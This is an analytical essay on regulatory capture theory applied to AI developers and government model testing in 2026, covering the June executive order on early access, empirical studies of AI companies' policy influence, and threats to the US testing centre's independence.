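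Neither theory explains how an agency can favour an industry while Congress is supervising it. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in 1991. In their model, a firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress doesn't, so Congress sends an agency to find out. The agency sometimes finds evidence that costs are low, which it can hide but not invent. If the agency reports nothing, Congress assumes that costs may be high and allows the firm more money than it needs.

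Call the firm's gain from concealment R. The firm can afford to spend up to R on rewarding the agency's officials for their silence. But bribery is illegal, so the reward has to come in disguise, perhaps as a well-paid job years later, and a dollar spent this way is worth only some fraction k of a dollar to the official. If Congress pays her s for an honest report, she does better by staying silent whenever the firm can offer more than that:

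k × R > s

Suppose concealment is worth $100 million to the firm, and each dollar it spends on favours is worth five cents to the official (k = 0.05). The firm could then offer her favours she values at up to $5 million, far more than any civil servant could expect as a bonus. Congress can respond by paying more for honest reports, making favours harder to give, or reducing what the firm gains from concealment. Laffont and Tirole emphasise the last option. In their model, Congress should accept a less efficient contract, with weaker incentives for the firm to cut costs, if that reduces the firm's gain from the agency's silence.

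A frontier developer might lose revenue if testers reported a dangerous ability and officials delayed the launch. To avoid that, it could offer an official a job or early access to its next model in return for hiding the evidence. Laffont and Tirole assume, however, that the official finds the evidence before she hides it. A developer that chooses which version of a model testers see may be able to keep them from finding the evidence at all, in which case it would not need to reward anyone.

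Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of this literature distinguishes a broad sense of capture, in which special interests influence any kind of government action, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Much of the disagreement about AI companies comes from people switching between these senses, since almost all lobbying counts as capture in the broad sense. Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella had earlier modelled officials who give in to threats. An official who would never take a favour may still back down if a company can cause her legal or political trouble. The campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, could affect other legislators in this way even if none of them receives a donation.

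Dal Bó called the empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Eight years later, Moss and Carpenter wrote in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that this was still broadly true, although the evidence was improving.

### Carpenter and Moss's stricter account

Carpenter and Moss believe that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They partly blame Stigler, who recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. The economist Roger Noll had already explained that anyone who looks for winners will find them, because every regulation moves money from some people to others.

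Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, by the industry's intent and action. They treat it as a matter of degree. Weak capture makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced both it and the agency.

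In the simplest version, capture is weak if a regulation's benefits still exceed its ordinary costs plus the harm that capture does, and strong if they fall short. Suppose a testing law brings benefits of $100 million a year and costs $60 million. If companies weaken it enough to destroy $25 million of the benefits, the law still brings a net $15 million a year and legislators should repair it. If they destroy $50 million, the law does more harm than good. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most agencies suffer from the weak kind at worst. But weak capture still needs a remedy, as ProMarket notes.

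Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. They think it has become much more common than the kind Stigler described. One of their examples is federal preemption in banking. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies decided that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

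Critics have accused AI companies of both kinds of capture, without always distinguishing them. Sacks accused Anthropic of supporting rules that would hurt start-ups, which would be capture that blocks entrants. Daniel Kokotajlo suspects that companies talk about regulation to weaken the political will behind it, which would be corrosive capture. Evidence for one kind may count against the other, since exempting small developers from a rule makes it less of a barrier to them but also means it covers fewer models.

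Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, which means one specific enough for evidence or argument to defeat it.
- Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted to bring this about, that it meant to, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

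They leave open how to measure the public interest. Some people would use what democratic majorities repeatedly choose over time, and others would use cost-benefit analysis. Someone alleging capture can use either measure, as long as they say which and defend the choice.

People who allege capture often point to an industry's motive without showing what the industry did. Carpenter and Moss respond by quoting one of P. D. James's crime novels: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Their example is the economist W. Kip Viscusi's argument about limits on cotton dust in factories. He noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the limits could also have survived because the public supported them or because changing any American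 regulation is slow and difficult.

David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined a famous case of alleged regulatory capture and found no evidence of improper influence. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. The stations would have had little need to exert improper influence, because every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision.

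An agency that follows political orders can also look captured. Many people regard the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, as a typical captured agency. Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour the industry came from voters and elected politicians, who had given the agency potentially conflicting aims. CAISI is in a similar position, since the Commerce Department wants it to enhance American AI as well as evaluate it. If CAISI evaluated a model leniently, it might be doing what its political superiors had asked.

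### Information capture

Companies can also gain control of a decision through the information they give officials. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when American agencies write rules. An agency must consider everything that people submit, and the law sets no limit on how much they may send. A well-funded company can keep an overstretched staff busy with letters, meetings, technical memoranda and appeals. Public interest groups eventually drop out when they run out of money or experts to read it all. The company's arguments then go largely unanswered, even if the officials are determined to resist its influence.

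Wagner's information capture can happen without anyone planning it. Companies may send agencies so much information because courts and agencies reward thoroughness. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would not be capture, because the industry has to intend the result. The public may suffer the same loss either way, but the remedies differ. Limiting the length of submissions might solve the problem if it is unintended, but a company that wanted to overwhelm an agency would look for another way to do it.

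In AI testing, officials are more likely to have too little information than too much. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley has warned of agencies that depend on information from the companies they regulate and lack the means to review it sceptically. People also reasonably use "information capture" for this dependence, if it goes so far that the industry shapes the agency's decisions. Excessive submissions show up in the public record, where Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that comments alone produce capture. Dependence on a developer for model access and test results may leave no public record.

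### Cultural capture

Regulators may favour an industry because they have come to see the world as its members do. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they see as belonging to their own group, consider to be of higher status, or know socially.

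Experiments support each part of this to some degree. Officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them at random. In another study, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. But small-stakes choices by students and soldiers are very different from a decision on a bank's capital, so these results show that the influence is possible but give little indication of its size.

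Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you", and explained that he was from the bank's regulator.

Something similar could happen in AI. The people who can test a frontier model often trained alongside those who build it, and a job at a developer usually offers more pay and prestige than one in government. These conditions don't show that any particular tester has gone easy on a friend. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that he cannot isolate the effect of cultural capture, because every regulatory decision has several causes.

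Carpenter and Moss accept that cultural capture can happen but hold it to the same requirements as any other kind. Widespread distrust of regulation among officials counts as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately caused it for their own benefit.

### Access, expertise and honest agreement

Suppose a developer proposes a scale for scoring jailbreaks, such as the one Anthropic was drafting in June 2026, and an official adopts it. If the developer only had a chance to explain its proposal, it had access. Access gives a company a chance to influence a decision, but the official could still have rejected the scale. Access is more worrying when critics of the proposal don't get a meeting.

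A regulator might adopt a developer's proposal because the developer knows the most about jailbreaks and her own tests support its method. In that case she has relied on expertise. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown that in complex fields an honest regulator's decisions may appear to favour the industry, because she needs information that only the industry has. The result may still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. His analysis also suggests why governments should train experts whose careers don't depend on the companies. An official who can rerun a developer's tests is much better placed to notice a mistake or a trick.

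The official may also have wanted a scale like this before she spoke to the company. Such honest agreement is especially hard to tell apart from cultural capture. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that separating the two was the hard part of writing his paper. A 1990s lawsuit shows why it is hard. Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card, which she said broke California law. During the case, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest, so under federal law only the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

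The timing looks bad for the regulator. But Kwak thinks its position is defensible, because freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. The regulator's officials may have sincerely believed this, perhaps partly because they spent so much time with bankers.

An official's earlier statements and decisions give some evidence of what she believed independently of a company. Capture is a weak explanation if she wrote in favour of the scale years before meeting the developer, and a stronger one if she changed her mind soon after a private meeting, though no new evidence had appeared. Her decision would count as capture only if the scale served the public worse than a realistic alternative and the developer had promoted it for its own advantage.

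### A test case: the June executive order

The early-access order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is a good test case because its terms changed shortly beforehand and reporters covered the lobbying. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory. By May, review had become voluntary. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model and ruled out licensing. Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May but called it off, and the order he signed twelve days later allowed up to 30 days. Lobbying in the final days can therefore explain the shorter window, but not the change from mandatory to voluntary review, which had already happened by May.

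Reports differ on who asked for the change. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and Politico, wrote that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning to warn that the reviews could slow AI development. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* added that the push succeeded because it appealed to sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. But according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg.

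The evidence about Sacks is stronger. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) relayed a Politico story that he first indicated he would not oppose the order, then told Trump that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice and that a later administration might make the vetting compulsory. In Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source said that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed for a mandatory one. CyberScoop reported that members of the industry had also lobbied against the earlier wording.

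An accuser would have to explain why a 90-day window would have served the public interest better than a 30-day one. She might claim that testers need at least 60 days to find a new model's most dangerous abilities and warn the owners of vulnerable networks. Someone could test that claim by comparing what testers find in the first month with what they find in the second. She would also have to weigh the harm from delay, including the harm if defenders got a useful security tool two months late. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of the order, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to attempt one. If she instead judged the public interest by democratic choice, she would have to account for the fact that an elected president made the decision and Congress had not asked for any particular window.

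**The change in policy.** The order's window was two-thirds shorter than the one in the May draft, so developers could release models and earn money from them sooner. But the draft was only a proposal, and compared with the rules in force before June, the order added a formal route for early access. The industry was also divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the May version. *Trump signs narrower executive order on AI oversight after industry objections* (2026) reported that industry insiders had wanted a window of about two weeks, so even the opponents seem to have got only part of what they asked for. Peltzman would have expected a compromise like this from a president trying to keep several groups happy.

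**The industry's action.** If the reports about Sacks are right, someone with large technology investments pressed for the change and got it. It is less clear whether that counts as action by the industry, because Sacks was both an investor and a presidential adviser. His call could have been lobbying or official advice, and his stated reasons fit both. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that he knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. He may simply have thought long reviews would be bad for the country.

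There are other explanations for the final terms. The lawyers writing on Mondaq saw the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes a Politico report that the administration was split into three camps. Sacks favoured a light approach, and Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a voluntary first look at new models, which is roughly what the order provides. Axios also reported that Trump was not keen on the earlier version. He had opposed AI regulation since the start of his term, so Sacks may have been telling him what he already thought.

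The public record is therefore weakest on harm to the public interest, because nobody has shown that the shorter window made people less safe. It also lacks good evidence of intent and of how much the calls changed Trump's mind. Dated drafts, White House call logs and officials' memos about the length of the window would help to assess causation. Even with all of these, a single order would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires regulation to move towards the industry consistently or repeatedly. If the order turned out to be part of such a pattern, it would probably be weak, corrosive capture, meaning that companies had weakened a safeguard that was still better than nothing.

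### Whether the standard is too strict

A critic could reply that hardly any real case would meet this standard. Companies seldom write down that they intend to harm the public, and a sensible lobbyist presents her client's interest as the public's. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until deregulation, comes closest to meeting their standard, yet they admit that proof of the industry's part in it "remains elusive". If even that case falls short, cases may fail the standard more because evidence is hard to get than because capture is rare.

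Secrecy makes capture harder to prove in AI. The accuser needs documents that the government and the companies control, and an agency that had been too friendly to a developer would have good reason to keep them private. Kwak's objection is broader, because cultural capture might leave no incriminating documents at all. He argues that we should still take it seriously, since rules against only bribery and similar conduct don't address any other kind of influence.

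Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may lead them to miss some cases of capture. They defend it by arguing that false accusations are currently more common than missed cases, and are harmful because people who believe an agency is captured often want to abolish it. Someone who wrongly concluded that developers controlled CAISI might close one of the few public bodies able to test the developers' models.

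This is a good reason to demand strong proof before closing an agency or calling an official captured, but not to wait for that proof before taking precautions. Conflict-of-interest rules apply without such proof, since they require only circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. The evidence on the June order is too weak to show that the industry captured the White House, but it is enough to justify asking officials to record who called them about a draft and what changes the callers wanted.

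## What studies of AI companies' influence have found

To find out whether AI companies regularly influence policy, researchers have looked beyond one disputed executive order to interviews, news reports, letters to regulators and congressional testimony. They have learned a lot about how companies try to influence policy, but much less about whether those attempts succeed.

### Interviews with policy experts

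In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how regulatory capture might happen in American AI policy. They wanted to know which policies experts would regard as captured, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how.

Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews in January and February of that year, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. He spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The team did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

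The researchers counted a policy as captured if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This standard is looser than Carpenter and Moss's because it doesn't require companies to have intended the harm. It was still hard to apply, because the interviewees disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

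Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and rules that bind the businesses using a model but not its developer.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which is what David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. Two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had little to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is out of date now that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public.

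A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it would then spend little more while its competitors had to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which it said would formalise existing practices, is consistent with this motive, but also with wanting careless competitors to behave better.

Wei then showed the interviewees a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The numbers below are counts of interviews, out of 17.

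| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Make their case to officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
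| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship, joint events and personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can read | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the bodies that write standards | 1 |

A think tank executive cited companies' voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, as an example of agenda-setting. Officials who are short of ideas may use such a policy as the starting point for a law. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and may be useful if the policy is good. Their examples of information management include OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models.

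The former staffer also said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than their critics do. Companies could have the same advantage in disputes about testing. When Anthropic and the government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious a jailbreak was, few outsiders could judge who was right.

Interviews are useful for learning what companies and officials do out of public view, which a researcher who read only press releases would miss. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that publicly supported regulation of general-purpose AI in early 2024 were much less supportive in private.

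The numbers in the table measure experts' opinions, not how often companies used a channel or how well it worked. The interviewees may have mentioned some channels only because Wei had listed them. He also found some interviewees through people the team knew, so the interviewees may have had similar views. The ranking has probably changed since early 2024, when only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important. Super PACs have since raised large sums to oppose state AI rules.

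Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues warned readers not to draw that conclusion from their work, because capture is hard to measure and AI policy can have many goals.

### Mechanisms in news coverage

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, wanted a fuller list of the mechanisms that make capture possible, along with the arguments that people use to justify them. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They combined what they found with earlier research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and arrived at 27 mechanisms in five categories:

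- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in a company they regulate
- market influence, such as getting small firms to oppose a rule
- evasion of the law, which covers breaking it, stretching its meaning, and retaliating against whistleblowers or regulators
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or exaggerating what a technology can do

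The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. Each period included a global AI summit (in the UK, South Korea and France), and the first also included the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The team narrowed 24,629 search results to Reuters articles with relevant headlines, then took a sample. In their online summary, Birhane and colleagues say all 100 articles came from around these events, but they chose only the Reuters articles that way.

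Two members of the team read each article separately and noted which mechanisms it described. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This made the final results more consistent, but they had agreed so little at the start that a different team might have ended up with quite different totals.

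The study found 249 instances of mechanisms of capture, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law. Companies ignored existing laws in 17% of the articles and stretched the meaning of laws in 14%, mostly in disputes over antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. Earlier research on capture had paid less attention to lawbreaking, so this is one of the study's more original findings.

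About half of the articles also contained an argument that could justify a mechanism. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12%). In eight articles, the competitiveness argument appeared alongside a government repeating the industry's position.

A sample like this can show which tactics reporters have noticed and which arguments go with them, and it can identify cases that deserve a closer look. The team found ten cases of the revolving door (people moving between government and industry), and in four of them an official still had a stake in a company while in office.

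A count of news articles can't show how common a tactic is, because reporters don't cover every tactic equally. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the researchers had shared with each other but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the shared articles and 5% of the Reuters articles. Companies were lobbying throughout the period, so the low Reuters figure for lobbying probably reflects what Reuters writes about during a summit. Because the two sources differ so much, the combined totals depend heavily on how many articles came from each.

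Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The average Reuters article contained about two mechanisms around the first two summits and about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, but the Paris summit may also have led reporters to write more about competition and deregulation.

The main difficulty is that a company can use one of the 27 mechanisms without capturing policy. One of them is "playing victim", or complaining publicly about unfair rules. A company can do this and still fail to change the rules, and sometimes the rules are unfair. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They also conclude that policymakers should treat corporate capture of AI regulation as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of tactics in news articles isn't enough to establish that.

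### Public comments to regulators

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and they often invite them when they are only considering one. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material. If they do, some of that material should appear in these comments, and Tran and colleagues looked for it there in November 2026.

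The researchers began with 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. All 40 had led to some government response, and together they had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from organised campaigns, and extra attachments, which left 2,664 comments.

The researchers measured evidence by counting the sources each comment cited. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against a set they had marked by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and about four in five of those it extracted were correct. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and other websites, and compared different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

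Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or civil society group cited nine or ten. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

This suggests that the industry isn't overwhelming officials with technical evidence. It also fits poorly with companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking", as Tran and colleagues point out. But trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did and government documents at more than twice the rate, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

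The researchers also checked whether commenters cited their own work, which could give officials a narrow view of the evidence. More than half did so at least once. About 5% of the commenters, or 38 organisations, accounted for 55% of these citations. Of the 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. About 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. These figures don't support the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed.

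The number of citations in a comment is a rough measure of its evidence, since a comment with many footnotes may still be misleading and a company may report its own test results without citing anything. A source's funding can also matter. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research that found opponents of tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest.

The "business" category includes every kind of company, so the results may not describe frontier developers. Public comments also leave out what developers tell government testers in private.

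### Senate hearings and arguments about safety

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied which ideas about AI came from the industry and whether senators took them up. She read about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and grouped the statements by theme.

One study found that industry witnesses said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies needed freedom to protect the country's lead and values. Senators from both the committee and the subcommittee said similar things.

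Her best example concerns AI's benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. If senators believe the benefits are certain, they may be less willing to pass a law that could delay them.

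Another example is weaker. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from him there. He may have heard it from someone else in the industry, or just used a common expression. It is hard to trace an idea to its source from testimony alone.

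Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Her appendix lists 21 people, eight labeled simply as industry and three with mixed labels, such as academia and industry. Industry was therefore the largest group, but whether it was a majority depends on how one counts people like Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher who had publicly called for a pause in AI development. Leach coded the testimony alone, so no second coder checked such choices. She also did not trace the ideas into the text of any bill.

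The witnesses in Leach's examples mostly cited AI's benefits, but a company can also use safety to argue against regulation. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge examined this in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). According to Tran and colleagues, Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

In a 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to accept a voluntary federal testing agreement in place of compliance with the state's own law. A developer that provides early access could therefore help testers and also use the arrangement to avoid stricter rules. But less than a year later OpenAI asked for mandatory federal evaluations, so safety arguments do not always favor voluntary standards.

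### Whether any study shows a changed policy

Suppose a developer opposes a bill's requirement for yearly audits, and the final law leaves it out. A staffer might tell an interviewer that the developer's lobbyists met the committee chairman three times. News articles might show that the company kept repeating the phrase "red tape", and a transcript might show the chairman using it too. Lobbying records would show how much the company lobbied that quarter, and its public comments would show what evidence it was willing to put in writing.

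All of this would make the developer's influence more plausible, but it wouldn't show that the audits would have survived if the developer had stayed silent, since the chairman might have disliked them from the start. To find out, a researcher needs a comparison, such as similar provisions that the industry ignored.

None of these studies of AI makes such a comparison, so none shows that companies changed a policy. Birhane and colleagues cite a stronger claim by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group said, based on documents it had obtained, that technology companies had reduced the safety obligations in the EU's AI rules. Successive drafts could confirm that the obligations became weaker, but showing that the companies were responsible would also require ruling out other causes, such as governments that wanted to protect their own AI firms.

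Researchers have been able to study business influence more extensively outside AI, because agencies in other fields have issued thousands of final rules. Tran and colleagues review this work, which has had mixed results. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. Later ones, with better data, found that agencies responded to comments and that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found at best weak links between the two.

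A newer study by the political scientist Alexander Love, covering 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, shows why influence is easy to overestimate. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies often cite comments, especially those from wealthy groups, to help defend the rule in court. An agency that quotes a developer's letter at length may therefore still reject its advice.

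Tran and colleagues couldn't run this kind of test on AI because many of the proposals they studied have not yet led to a rule. Such tests should become easier as agencies and states issue more rules.

### What a study of early access would need

These studies do not isolate the effect of early access either. Wei finished his interviews six months before the first American agreements with developers. Birhane and colleagues list 27 mechanisms, which include private meetings but not a company's choice of which officials may see a new model. Their nearest category, economic coercion of a government, covers only explicit threats, and a developer can quietly withhold a model without making one. Public comments and Senate testimony are unlikely to reveal the terms of a private testing arrangement.

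A simple approach would be to compare government reports on models that testers received early with reports on models that they downloaded or bought after release. If the reports on early-access models were more favorable, the reason might be that testers depend on the developers, or that those models are safer. Many of the models that American testers download are also Chinese, and officials may have political reasons to judge them harshly.

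A better study would compare each published report with the testers' own raw results. Reviewers who didn't know the developer's name could score the raw results for seriousness, and other reviewers could score the report. The study could then compare open models, whose developers have no access to withhold, with models whose developers could refuse access next time. For example, the raw results might average 7 out of 10 for both groups, while the reports average 6.5 for open models and 5 for the others. That would mean testers softened their reports by 1.5 points more when they depended on the developer for access. The reviewers would have to allow for details that testers had removed for security reasons, since leaving these out could also make a report look milder.

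Researchers could study how early access affects policy by comparing companies that signed early-access agreements at different times. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Researchers would need dated records of what each company asked officials to do and which requests officials granted. Suppose officials granted 20% of the second group's requests before May 2026 and 35% afterwards, while the rate for companies without agreements rose from 20% to 30%. Early access might then explain the extra five percentage points. The same records could also show governments influencing companies, if companies softened their demands after signing.

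This comparison would still have problems. There are very few frontier developers, and a company may sign an agreement because its relations with the government are already improving. Companies often ask for the same thing, so a rule that one of them wins may benefit the rest. They also make many requests in private, so researchers would need records that only the companies and the government have.

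Researchers could also compare drafts that UK AISI wrote before, during and after it lost access in September 2026. The White House seems to have caused the interruption, so it is less likely to reflect how the institute and a developer felt about each other than if a quarrel between them had caused it. But it lasted only a few weeks, and testers who expected to regain access would still have had a reason to be careful.

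Even clear evidence that early access leads officials to grant more of a developer's requests would not prove capture, which also requires that policy became worse for the public. Officials might grant more requests because the tests showed that the developer was right. Researchers could check this by looking separately at requests unrelated to the tests, such as tax breaks for data centres. If early access also helped a company get those, what officials learned from its models would probably not explain why.

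## Separating advocacy from government testing

In 2026, the White House interfered with the US government's AI testing centre more openly than any developer did. The centre needs protection from both the White House and developers, but most proposals for protecting AI testers from influence focus on the companies.

### The US centre at the end of 2026

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed his order on early access, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this in a story that Hindustan Times also ran, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was not complete at first, since the centre had published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by July. Officials may have exempted foreign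 models, but nobody has confirmed this.

The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) said that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and that the centre was still not publishing in November. It put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put this year's total nearer $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend about $14.6 million a year on federal lobbying at the rate they reported for July to September, close to the higher estimate of the centre's funding.

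The centre has had only an acting director since July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October Reuters had reported a senior Commerce official's claim that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, one of the people who told the centre to stop publishing was already helping to run it.

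Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. They have a point, because the centre had little influence in its old position. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it off the market in June, but the results had little effect on that decision.

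Nothing in the reporting suggests that a developer asked for the silence, and OpenAI was talking to officials about preserving the centre's power. Rules that only limited companies' contact with government would not have helped.

### A legal basis and a protected budget

No statute sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can shrink, redirect or close it without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million.

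A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who worry about losing their jobs after an election. It would not guarantee the centre's funding, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend a sum, and the appropriations committees can still provide less each year.

Congress could better protect the centre's budget by funding it for several years at a time or by giving it a source of income outside the annual budget process. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half, so even this protection lasts only as long as lawmakers want it to. Protected funding would also make it harder for Congress to discipline the centre for bad work.

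The White House removed Collin Burns as the centre's director within days, and a statute would not necessarily have prevented that. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the president's power to dismiss the single head of an independent agency. Congress can more easily protect the centre's existence and duties than its director.

### What OpenAI asked for

Two Associated Press reports seem to conflict on whether AI companies want a stronger centre. In the September report, carried by the Los Angeles Times, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the centre, said the companies weren't calling for more oversight from it. According to the November report, OpenAI had asked policymakers by August to give the centre more money and support.

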